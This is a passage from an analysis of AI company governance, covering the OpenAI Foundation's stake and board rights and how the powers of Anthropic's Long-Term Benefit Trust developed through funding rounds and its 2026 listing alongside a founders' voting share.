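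California matters more because it has power over the Foundation itself. In response to a public records request from the coalition, its attorney general confirmed that the office was investigating OpenAI. As Bracy and Aguilar relate it, the confirmation doesn't reveal what the investigation covers. If it concerns the conditions of the restructuring, the likely remedies would make OpenAI keep them, including the condition that the Foundation retain its Class N shares, which would protect its right to elect the board. A dispute about the price the nonprofit accepted could conceivably lead to a larger stake for it. An investigation could still lower the value of the Foundation's shares by delaying the listing or leading to costly restrictions on the business, but there is no obvious way it would reduce the Foundation's percentage.

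Elon Musk's lawsuit had the most potential to upset both the Foundation's equity stake and its right to elect OpenAI's board. The restructuring created the Foundation's ordinary equity and its OpenAI Class N shares together, so a ruling that the nonprofit's assets had been misused might have led the court to undo part of the restructuring. The Foundation could then have lost its stake and received some other claim, perhaps a better one, and the rules for choosing the board would have been open again. But the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the equity and the right to elect the board stayed as they were.

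Because the jury ruled on timing, it didn't decide whether the nonprofit had received a fair price or whether its directors had acted in line with its purpose. An appeal would have to overturn the timing finding before a court could reach those questions, and even then another trial would be more likely than a direct change in ownership. The finding concerns Musk's own delay, so it doesn't prevent California or Delaware from enforcing the conditions they negotiated.

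### What only a public prospectus can settle

Before OpenAI can sell shares to the public, it must publish a prospectus describing its owners, share classes and the risks of investing. Until then, several numbers in the calculations above are estimates, and some of the open questions also affect the board-election right.

| Unknown | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The Foundation's exact number of shares, and whether it has sold any | Would confirm or correct the estimate of about 22% |
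| The terms of Amazon's conditional $35 billion | Decides how much dilution the listing itself causes |
| The warrant's size and set price, and what happens to it if another company buys OpenAI before 2040 | Decides how much of the lost percentage the Foundation could recover |
| The votes attached to the shares the public buys | Decides whether public stockholders can help remove a director |
| The charter that will apply after the listing | Shows whether OpenAI Class N keeps all its present powers |
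| Contracts that give investors a veto over decisions of the board | Could limit what the Foundation's directors can do without changing who appoints them |

The draft that OpenAI filed in June may already answer most of these questions, but the company can revise it until the sale. Its ownership figures will need updating because OpenAI filed it after the March round closed but before the autumn round began.

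## Anthropic's Class T stock from 2023 to September 2026

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust held Class T stock, which gave it the right to elect directors but no economic stake that fundraising could dilute. That right expanded as the founders' ownership percentages shrank, and from November 2024 the trust could elect a majority of the board. In practice, its power also depended on who could change the stock's terms and whether the trustees filled the seats they controlled.

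### The design in 2023

Anthropic planned a body of this kind almost from the beginning. In 2021 it wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its Series A, its first large funding round. The committee would not elect a director until 2023, so in the meantime the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the structure. Anthropic created Class T stock when its third round, the Series C, closed in May 2023.

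According to Anthropic, the trustees have no financial interest in the company and are paid only for their time. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search and left later appointments to the trustees. The first five were Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of the charity group Effective Ventures, Neil "Buddy" Shah, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

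The trustees still have close ties to the company. According to Morley and colleagues, the outside lawyers on the project, the trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive before appointing a new trustee. The trustees can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but the company may withhold some, for example to protect customers' confidential data. The company can also enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough equity for long enough.

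The trust's purpose is more balanced than the OpenAI Foundation's. Its trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of people it affects, so a trustee who ignored investors would arguably breach that duty. The trust's purpose mirrors the company's, so the wording of the company's mission matters too. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 certificate of incorporation committed Anthropic to developing AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", while every later version up to 2024 refers to humanity's "long term benefit".

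Anthropic expected the trust to intervene in rare, extreme decisions rather than ordinary business, for example by making sure executives have reason to test a new model for catastrophic risks even if a rival might release its own first.

### From one director to a majority

The trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, and then three. Anthropic said it phased in this right because a young company works best with few people to satisfy, and because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure.

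The exact timetable became public in 2024, when Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, obtained the certificate from the State of Delaware. The last step was due on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. In the comments on a forum copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reader quotes this definition and Stein-Perlman confirms that the date fell in November 2024. The board must therefore have made its determination around March 2024, when Amazon added $2.75 billion to its investment.

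The fundraising that diluted the other stockholders also brought the trust's board majority forward by two and a half years. A fundraising milestone suits a mission holder well, because the company can't raise large sums without also handing over the board seats. Investors who dislike the arrangement know about it before they invest.

### Why funding rounds left the right intact

Anthropic's early rounds raised $124 million in 2021, $580 million in 2022 and $450 million in May 2023. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total raised by the time of the listing at $141 billion. Most of that came in a few rounds. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that the last of them, in May 2026, valued the company at $965 billion, including the new cash.

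| Round | New money | Company value afterwards | New shares as a fraction of the company (f) | Directors the trust could elect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% | A majority |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% | A majority |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | A majority |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | A majority |

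A shareholder that bought nothing in these four rounds kept about 75% of its original percentage stake. If the trust had started 2025 with a 26% stake like the OpenAI Foundation's, it would have had about 19.6% after the Series H. The real loss would have been larger, because this calculation leaves out shares issued to employees and to investors whose loans converted into stock.

Dilution had reduced each of the seven co-founders' stakes to about 2% of the company by 2026, or roughly 14% together. Reversing the effect of the four rounds gives each founder about 2.7% before the Series E, so most of their dilution had happened earlier, when the company's valuation was lower and it had to sell larger fractions of itself. They had no special votes to offset their smaller stakes. When the company began planning a founders' share class for the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting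 Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted that its leaders had never had extra voting power before.

Large investors also got fewer votes than their money would normally buy. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon and Google took non-voting stock and that Amazon agreed to cap its stake at 12%. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX held an early stake of roughly 8% in Anthropic. After FTX went bankrupt, its estate sold the shares to institutions in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. An economic stake can go to the highest bidder in this way, but the trust has no creditors like FTX's, and its share has no value to bid for.

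In the funding rounds, investors also obtained rights that limited the trust's power in some respects. By March 2025 the certificate provided that some board decisions could require the approval of either the investors' own director or at least 61% of the directors. The trust's majority of three directors out of five, or 60%, fell just short. An unpublished agreement with investors listed the decisions, which might have included dismissing the chief executive. According to loops, who read the September 2026 certificate, this rule had been removed, but the agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

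Investors without votes can also attach conditions to their money. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If directors chosen by the trust wanted to hold back a profitable model, they would have to consider whether the company could do without that money. This might well change how they vote, even though the Class T stock used to elect them would be unaffected.

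### Who could change Class T

In 2023 Anthropic's lawyers described three ways to change the trust or its powers. First, the trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. Second, the trustees and the company's directors could agree on one, but only until the trust could elect a majority of the board, because after that the trust would have been on both sides of the agreement and could have rewritten its own powers. Third, a supermajority of stockholders could vote for a change. Anthropic called this vote a "failsafe" and justified it by the experimental nature of the trust.

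The lawyers did not disclose the size of the supermajority. Stein-Perlman (2024) published the figures in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The certificate calls the required supermajority the "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders could reach it by either of two routes, and both became harder one year after the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
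|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by three groups | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock, and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the Series A, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| One combined vote | 75% of all voting power | 85% of all voting power |

Neither count includes Class T or the non-voting preferred stock. The certificate that Stein-Perlman read in June 2024 already contained both the 75% and 85% figures, and the increase from one to the other took effect on schedule. Some accounts of the trust incorrectly suggest that the company tightened the rule later.

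An example with partly invented numbers illustrates how hard the threshold was to reach. Suppose that the founders own 14% of the company in equal shares, that a quarter of the company's stock is non-voting, and that every other share has one vote. The founders then have 14/75 of the votes, or about 18.7%, and everyone else has 81.3%. Before November 2025, the other shareholders could have changed the trust's powers without any founder's support. Afterwards, even if they all voted together, they would have needed at least two of the seven founders to reach 85%.

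The separate votes offered an easier way to weaken the trust if the founders were willing. Six of the seven founders, half of the Series A holders and three quarters of the other voting preferred stock would have been enough, without any employee's vote. Some Series A investors may have been reluctant, since they included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. Still, the threshold protected the trust much better against outside investors than against founders and investors acting together.

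An amendment also needed votes from at least 75% of the board. On a full board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the trust's three. On a board of seven, it would mean six, including at least three of the trust's four. Since the trust could remove its own directors, it could probably have blocked any amendment at the board vote if it had enough warning and had filled its seats.

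The trust had not always filled its board seats. For about a year, the board had four directors, and the trust had elected only one of them, the technology executive Jay Kreps. If the amendment rule counted only serving directors, the other three made up exactly 75% of the board and could have approved an amendment without him, though it would still have needed to pass the stockholder vote.

### Whether stockholders could override the trust at all

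Based on these figures, stockholders could apparently disempower the trust if enough of them agreed, but another clause in the same certificate seemed to prevent it. Stein-Perlman read that clause to mean that Class T would exist forever unless the trust chose to convert it into ordinary stock, and that the company could not disempower the holder while Class T existed. He called this reading "crazy", suspected that he had misunderstood, and set it aside in a footnote.

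Two years later loops came to much the same view and found no provision that would let other stockholders override the trust. Under the September 2026 certificate, converting Class T required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. The September amendment had also merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, which didn't change its power because it had held all of them.

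Neither writer is a corporate lawyer, but they reached similar conclusions from different versions of the document, which makes a misreading less likely. Delaware's default rule on class votes also supports those conclusions, because a sole holder can normally veto a harmful change to its class. But Morley and colleagues described one harmonized set of amendment procedures for the certificate, the trust agreement and the related contracts, including the one that bypassed the trustees. It would be odd for the certificate to omit that procedure.

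The most plausible explanation is that the override was in the trust agreement. That agreement could, for example, require the trustees to consent once enough stockholders had voted, or let the stockholders replace the trustees. The certificate's requirement for the trust's consent would then offer little protection, because the stockholders could control whether the trust consented. Loops also concluded that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement.

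Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when loops wrote on October 7, 2026, so outsiders could not check its terms. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. A voting agreement, to which the trust was apparently a party, was also unpublished. Loops thought it might require the trust to choose directors in a particular way.

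Bilanz adds that the trust can block important company decisions. The two readings of the certificate suggest a weaker right, to advance notice. The company had to tell the trust before it transferred a sufficiently capable model, and five calendar days before a transfer of stock with half or more of the votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred the second rule to start at 2% of the votes, though he wasn't sure what the downsides would be for the company. Notice gives the trust time to ask its directors to vote against a deal. The OpenAI Foundation negotiated consent rights in 2025 that let it refuse a sale or merger even after OpenAI's directors have approved it.

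### The argument that the trust might be powerless

Stein-Perlman had looked up the certificate because he had argued shortly before that Anthropic had not disclosed how many stockholders had to agree before they could overrule the trustees, even though it pointed to the trust as a reason to believe that it would put safety above profit. He thought a supermajority might be easy to assemble if a few investors, such as Amazon and Google, held most of the votes.

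He also argued that the stockholders might never need to use this power, because trustees who know that stockholders can take away their authority may avoid any decision that would provoke them. Anthropic could easily have published a few percentages, and he took its failure to do so as a sign that they were unflattering.

The certificate resolved part of this. After looking into who owned what, Stein-Perlman tentatively called the threshold "super reasonable", so his inference from Anthropic's silence seems to have been wrong about the percentages. He had also worried that stockholders might use their right to enforce the trust to take it over. An independent person told him that the right is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trust breaks its own rules, though he had not verified this. It later became public that Amazon and Google, the two investors he had worried about most, held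 no voting shares and so could not vote to override the trust.

He could not work out who held the remaining votes, because only some Series C shares carried votes. The certificate also contained nothing about the trust agreement, which he expected to be the source of most of the stockholders' power over the trust. He asked Anthropic to publish the agreement, or at least to let someone he trusted read it in confidence and report any serious concerns.

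His point about unused threats is harder to dismiss, although it applies to fewer situations than he first feared. Once any override needed the support of some founders, outside investors could not easily threaten the trust unless founders joined them. The two groups would probably be on the same side if the trustees ever tried to replace Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a co-founder, over a safety dispute that threatened the share price. A trust would matter most in this sort of case, which is close to what happened at OpenAI in 2023.

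Anthropic's defense of the failsafe is a reasonable case for having an override and making it hard to use. Self-selecting trustees with no money at stake could turn out to be incompetent or captured by some other interest, and nobody could correct them if the structure were permanent. But this doesn't explain why the public, whose interests the trust exists to protect, could not read the terms.

### Empty seats and the chief executive's tie-break

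The trust often used its powers late. It was due to elect its first director in the fall of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice of Kreps until May 2024. Matheny left the trust in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and that summer Stein-Perlman complained that the trustees had replaced neither. In November 2024 the trust gained the right to elect a third director, when it had elected only one. Its second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, joined the board in May 2025.

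By October 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, and the number allotted to the trust had grown to four. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) names the directors just before the planned listing, and loops gives the group that elected each one.

| Director | Background | Elected by |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President, co-founder and chair of the board | Common stockholders |
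| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | Holders of voting preferred stock |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust |
| Vacant | | The trust |

Kreps had left the vacant seat in May, and more than five months later the trust had not filled it. Under the certificate, the chief executive gets an extra vote if the directors split evenly, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest. The vacancy left the trust's three directors and three others on the board, so if the two groups disagreed, Dario Amodei's extra vote would decide the matter for his side.

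He could not break a tie in a vote on his own dismissal, because he would have a conflict of interest. But a tied motion fails, so he would keep his job unless one of the other three directors voted against him or he had to abstain altogether. For at least five months, the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but the directors it had elected were not a majority.

The trustees could have secured their board majority at any time by choosing a fourth director, and they may have known that no contested vote was coming. Finding someone qualified who had no conflict with a company of this size may also have taken time. Loops guessed that Kreps himself left because of a conflict. But the trust would have lacked its majority in a sudden crisis, and the OpenAI board of 2023 had only days to act once its dispute began.

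Directors chosen by the trust held some influential positions on the board. Narasimhan and Liddell made up the safety and risk committee, and Hastings was the lead independent director, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

### A trustee who became an executive

The trust also had trouble keeping its own seats filled. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court and then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Kahn reports that he left the trust in August, after about seven months, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

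Cuéllar gave up his role as a trustee to become an executive at Anthropic, so he did not help oversee the company while working for it. But other trustees might now hope for senior jobs there, which would give them a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company's leaders, who decide whom to hire. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, but bans on owning stock do not remove this incentive. A waiting period of a year or two between leaving the trust and joining the company would help, though it might also deter some good candidates.

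There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job affected any decision Cuéllar made as a trustee. His departure left only three of the five trustee seats filled. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, filled one of the two vacancies in October, joining Shah, Ben Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security research institute.

Of the original five, only Shah remained. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the areas of expertise it wants in trustees, but the four serving in October were best known for their work in global health, economics, national security and physics. Mowshowitz thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Their expertise may be enough for choosing capable directors, but it would help less if they had to judge for themselves whether those directors were right about a dangerous model, since none of them had Christiano's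 experience of AI safety research.

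## Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026: Class T beside a founders' share

The trust can still elect four of Anthropic's seven directors after the listing. But just before the listing closed, Anthropic issued a founders' share, Class F, that has more votes than all the ordinary stock combined. It also authorized a special voting class for its employees. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

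### The offering

Anthropic set the price at $83 a share on November 18, 2026, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. According to its pricing announcement (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic offered 980 million Class A shares and gave the banks running the sale an option on 147 million more. The banks used the full option, which brought the sale to 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion (closing statement, Anthropic, 2026). The company received $91.6 billion, and existing stockholders who sold some of their shares received the rest.

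Anthropic also sold 313 million Class N shares, which have almost no votes, to seven business partners for $26.0 billion. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, and they paid the same $83 a share. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees and expenses.

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. It issued about 1.42 billion of them in the two sales, or 7.8% of the total after the sales, so a holder that started with 26% and bought nothing would have fallen to 24.0%. The sales did not dilute the trust because it had no percentage stake.

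The cash also made Anthropic somewhat less dependent on conditional funding. Google had agreed to provide up to another $20 billion if Anthropic met certain conditions. According to Zinner, Google's purchase in the private sale brought in about $10 billion at once and reduced the conditional amount to $10 billion. But Anthropic will probably need outside money again. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That cash and the proceeds together would cover less than a third of those commitments, and the rest would have to come from revenue, loans or new shares.

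### The five share classes

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General matters and the directors the trust does not elect, with one vote per share | A full share of the company's value |
| Anthropic Class N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google, plus the Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
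| Class T (one share) | The trust | The election and removal of a majority of the board | Nothing |
| Class F (one share) | The Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own | The same matters as Class A, with 50.1% of the total vote | Nothing |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | Nothing |

If a partner sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally turn into Class A. A pension fund that bought Google's Anthropic shares would therefore get votes that Google did not have. Those votes would dilute other Class A holders' votes but not the founders' 50.1%.

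The 50.1% and the trust's board majority apply to different votes, and Popular AI (2026) warns against adding them together in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The trust has no say in an ordinary stockholder resolution, and the Founder LLC has no say in who fills the trust's four seats, though between them they can elect the whole board.

Investors lost influence over the three remaining seats. Holders of voting preferred stock used to fill one of them. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, says that Class F and Class A now elect all three together. Since Class F has a majority of those votes, the founders can choose all three directors, including the successor to the preferred holders' director. This power came from the other stockholders, and the trust still fills four seats.

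The trust's power over the board also helps the founders, because it makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and so exempts it from having an independent nominating and governance committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee.

Popular AI, citing the S-1, notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust can advise the company and choose directors, but it can't order the company to hold back a model. OpenAI's safety committee has that power directly.

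### How the founders' share works

Anthropic's charter gives Class F a fixed percentage of the vote rather than a fixed number of votes. Let A be the number of Class A votes and F the number of Class F votes. Then F / (F + A) = 0.501, so

F = (0.501 / 0.499) × A, or about 1.004 × A.

The founders' share therefore always carries slightly more votes than all the Class A shares combined. If Anthropic issues another 1,000 Class A shares, Class F gains about 1,004 votes. The percentage applies to matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the three directors outside the trust's control.

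The Founder LLC has seven members: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. A majority of them decides how to cast the Class F vote, so while all seven remain members, any four can direct it, even if Dario Amodei disagrees.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split 3–3 over a proposed merger. If 60% of the Class A votes favor the merger, 60% of the Class F votes also count in favor. The total is then 60%, so the Class A holders, including the public, decide the outcome. This rule matters mainly when a founder has left or abstains, because seven founders who all take a side on a yes-or-no question can't tie.

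The founders would still have some influence in a deadlock because they each also own about 240 million Class A shares. Rijo found in the filing's exhibits that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. A founder who gives shares to charity may therefore not always lose the votes attached to them.

A founder can lose LLC membership by leaving the company, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say over Class F. The remaining 2% would be 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at the offer price. Four founders with that many shares each would together own about 0.1% of Anthropic and direct a majority of the general vote.

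The founders' share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. With three left, two would form a majority and could direct 50.1% of the vote. According to the Reuters report, co-founders "or their successors" count toward the minimum, and there is a transition period after the number falls too low. Class F could therefore outlast the founders' careers, depending on how freely they can name successors.

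### What happens if Class A doubles

The following example compares the founders' financial stake, their votes and the trust's board seats. It uses the share counts above, 18 billion in total and 1.68 billion held by the founders, and an invented split of the total into 12 billion Class A and 6 billion Anthropic Class N shares. Anthropic then issues another 12 billion Class A shares, and the founders buy none.

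| | At the listing | After Class A doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 12 billion | 24 billion |
| All shares with economic rights | 18 billion | 30 billion |
| Founders' economic stake | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Votes that Class F carries | 12.05 billion | 24.10 billion |
| Class F's portion of the general vote | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Extra portion from the founders' own Class A shares | 7.0% | 3.5% |
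| Directors the trust can elect | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The founders' starting stake is lower than the roughly 14% estimated before the listing, probably because the 18 billion total includes stock options and other shares that Anthropic has not yet issued.

Doubling Class A reduces the founders' economic percentage by two fifths but does not change their Class F vote. Gifts would reduce their stake further. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the offer price. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. If the founders fulfilled the pledges, their combined stake in the example would be 1.9% before the doubling and 1.1% afterwards, while their Class F vote would stay at 50.1%.

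The founders now have the same kind of protection from dilution that the trust has had since 2023. Apart from ownership, the main difference between the two special shares is that the trust's gives it control of most of the board, while the founders' gives them control of the stockholder vote.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. Faisal reports that this was about 5% of the company's fully diluted shares on June 30, a total that includes shares promised but not yet issued. The holding was worth about $70 billion at the offer price and $74 billion a few days after trading began.

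The fund has an economic stake, so new shares dilute it. It would own about 4.7% of an 18-billion-share company, and 2.8% after the doubling in the example. The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints OpenAI's board, has a much larger stake of about 22%. At Anthropic, the fund holds the charitable money, while a separate trust holds the right to elect directors.

The fund's shares give the trust no financial power. Class T earns nothing, and the trust can't sell the fund's stock to pay for a lawsuit or buy new shares. It also can't use the fund to win a stockholder vote, because Anthropic Class N stock has no vote on ordinary matters. The trust elects most of the company's directors, so it could influence the fund through them to the extent that the board oversees the fund.

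This separation helps the trustees. If they chose directors who delayed a product and Anthropic's share price fell by 10%, the fund would lose about $7 billion, but the trust's own assets would be unaffected. The OpenAI Foundation would have to consider how a similar loss would affect its own plans for grants. Anthropic's directors might still care about the fund's loss, particularly if it had already promised money to charities.

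### Which routes around Class T remain

Delaware's default rules let the board and a majority of the voting stock approve a merger, a sale of the main assets or a conversion. At Anthropic, the founders can now provide that stockholder majority alone or withhold it. If a majority of founders opposed a merger, all the Class A holders outside the founding group could not together reach 50% of the vote.

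The founders don't control the board, however. If all seven seats are filled, the three directors they can elect need the support of one of the trust's four to send a merger to a vote. The trust can remove a director who seems likely to side with them, if it acts in time. The founders would not get a majority by replacing their own three directors.

A charter amendment that weakened Class T would be harder, because it would need the board's approval and the founders' votes, and under Delaware's default rule the trust could also veto it as the sole holder of its class. Enlarging the board wouldn't help the founders either, because the trust elects a majority of directors whatever the board's size.

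So neither the founders nor the trust can use these routes alone. A takeover bidder would need to persuade both a majority of the founders and at least one trust-elected director. Before the listing, outside stockholders held a large majority of the votes and could, at least in theory, have approved a merger without the founders.

This balance depends on the trust filling its fourth seat, which was still vacant in October. With three directors on each side, the founders could win a vote without support from the other side if the chief executive still has the tie-breaking vote that the September charter gave him.

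### An override by founders and employees

One route to the earlier override required separate votes by two groups of preferred stockholders. The public company has five classes of common stock and elects no directors through preferred stock, so that route could hardly have survived unchanged, and Anthropic had to decide who would replace those groups.

Mowshowitz's answer, among his main conclusions from the S-1, is that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". Three descriptions of the employees' class fit that reading:

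- The cover of Anthropic's S-1 limits Class E to "certain limited matters" and refers readers to the sections on governance and capital stock for details.
- Popular AI describes its votes as covering "specified protections".
- Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported before the filing that Class E would provide tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

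Together, the descriptions suggest that if the founders want to end or reduce the trust's power and the trust refuses, the employees decide. The founders would then need the employees' support but not that of Amazon, Google or the public. This is an inference from short descriptions, and a tie-breaking vote could work differently. For example, employees might be able to side with the trust where the founders would otherwise win.

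The trust's veto over charter amendments need not prevent such an override. Delaware lets a charter make a share's rights depend on an outside event, as long as the charter clearly explains how. A clause could end Class T's board rights if the founders and employees both voted to end them. That would not amend the share's terms, so the trust would have no class vote. The unpublished trust agreement that loops wrote about in October could do the same by requiring the trustees to give way after a successful vote.

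Anthropic has clearly planned for the possibility that the trust loses its share. KSL reports that the S-1 allows for Class T to end or pass to another holder, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if a new holder had no commitment to the mission, the board would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. That is some protection, but the balancing duty in Delaware law leaves directors a great deal of discretion.

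Much depends on how large the required employee vote is and whether senior staff have more votes than other employees. If a bare majority is enough, the founders could win while nearly half the staff opposed them, whereas a three-quarters requirement would let a quarter of the votes protect the trust. A high threshold mainly helps when employees are divided. It would have done little in a case like OpenAI's, where about 97% of the staff signed the letter against the board.

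### What a dispute might look like

Suppose the trust's four directors vote to delay a new model, the other three vote against, and the founders think the delay will put Anthropic dangerously far behind its rivals.

The board approves the delay 4–3. Class F has no role because this is a board decision, and the founders can't remove any of the four directors who supported it. The founders can try to change one director's mind. They can also warn that they will leave, which would probably worry the board more than a vote by ordinary stockholders would.

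Removing the trust's power instead requires at least four of the seven founders to agree. On Mowshowitz's reading, they must then win over the employees. The trust and its directors stay in place unless the employees agree, in which case the trust loses its power even though it hasn't broken any rule and its directors won the original vote.

The same procedure could follow if the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023. They could do so by a vote of 4–3. If they dismissed him without cause, he might keep his place in the Founder LLC and vote on whether to overrule the trust. The other voters would include his sister and five colleagues who have worked with him since they left OpenAI in 2020.

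OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023 and forced the board to change course by threatening to move to Microsoft. A formal vote would let Anthropic's employees reach a similar result without leaving, which would remove one obstacle that slows a challenge to the trust. But the vote would also let employees reject the founders' proposal without risking the company's collapse, and a proper voting period could give the trust time to explain its position.

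### Protection from investors, or control by founders

Class F protects the trust from investors. A public stockholder with 20% of Class A would have about 10% of the general vote. Even if every other outside holder joined in, they couldn't elect a director or approve a merger if the founders opposed it. They also can't threaten an override, because it requires the founders' consent. Anthropic warns in the S-1 that its structure may lead to decisions against buyers' financial interests. Future investors can demand a lower price or refuse to buy, but they can't claim that Anthropic promised to put returns first.

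The founders may also be better guardians of the mission than the public would be. The S-1 cites two decisions as examples of commercial restraint. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators. The second decision is weaker evidence, because Anthropic also wanted to save computing power for its other work. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads it as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone.

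If the founders give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, each would still have stock worth about $4 billion at the offer price. The gifts would reduce their financial reason to oppose a costly safety decision but not remove it, and the pledges aren't binding. Their belief that Anthropic should stay at the front of the field may influence them more than the money does.

Employees are an uncertain check on the founders. Many probably joined because of the company's mission, and they understand its models better than most outside investors do. But the founders are among their managers, and employees who own Class A stock gain when its price rises. They also have reason to fear a long fight that drives colleagues away. An employee vote is most useful if the charter lets employees vote privately, sets a high threshold and requires the founders to explain why they want to overrule the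 trust.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when Anthropic's commercial interests and its mission conflict. The trust's directors can say no first. If the founders agree with them, public investors have no obvious way to reverse the decision. If the founders disagree, the employees may decide whether the trust keeps its power. The trust therefore looks safer in a dispute with public investors than it was before the listing, but it may be weaker in a dispute with management, which it is the board's main job to oversee.

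That comparison is uncertain because founders and investors together could already overrule the trust under the old rules. Under the new override, investors can neither help overrule the trust nor prevent it by refusing. The trust is better off if employees are harder to persuade than those investors were.

The directors elected by the trust probably had some influence over this bargain. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that Anthropic was asking stockholders to approve the founders' class. The charter change also needed the board's approval. The three directors outside the trust's control could not form a majority alone, and Dario Amodei had a conflict of interest that should have stopped him from breaking a tie. So at least one trust-elected director almost certainly supported the change or let it pass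 by being absent. They may have judged that listing without a founders' veto would be more dangerous for the mission.

### After the founders' share ends

When Class F ends, Class A holders will have all the general votes. They will elect the three directors whom the founders now choose, while the trust will still elect the majority. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, although it will have to do so through the directors it elects.

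KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. Seven directors might split into groups of two, two and three, with one group up for election each year. A hostile investor might need several elections to win all three of the public's seats and would still lack a majority. But slower elections could make it harder for the trust to correct a bad choice. Delaware's default rule for boards with staggered terms lets stockholders remove directors only for cause, so the trust needs the charter to preserve its power to remove its own directors without cause.

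The trust would also lose the protection that the founders' 50.1% gives it against outside buyers. A bidder that bought most of Class A could approve a merger in the stockholder vote, and would need only the public's three directors and one of the trust's four to get it through the board. A clause requiring Class T's consent to mergers would then matter much more to the trust than it does today.

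## Ben and Jerry's: a mission board with contractual rights and no equity

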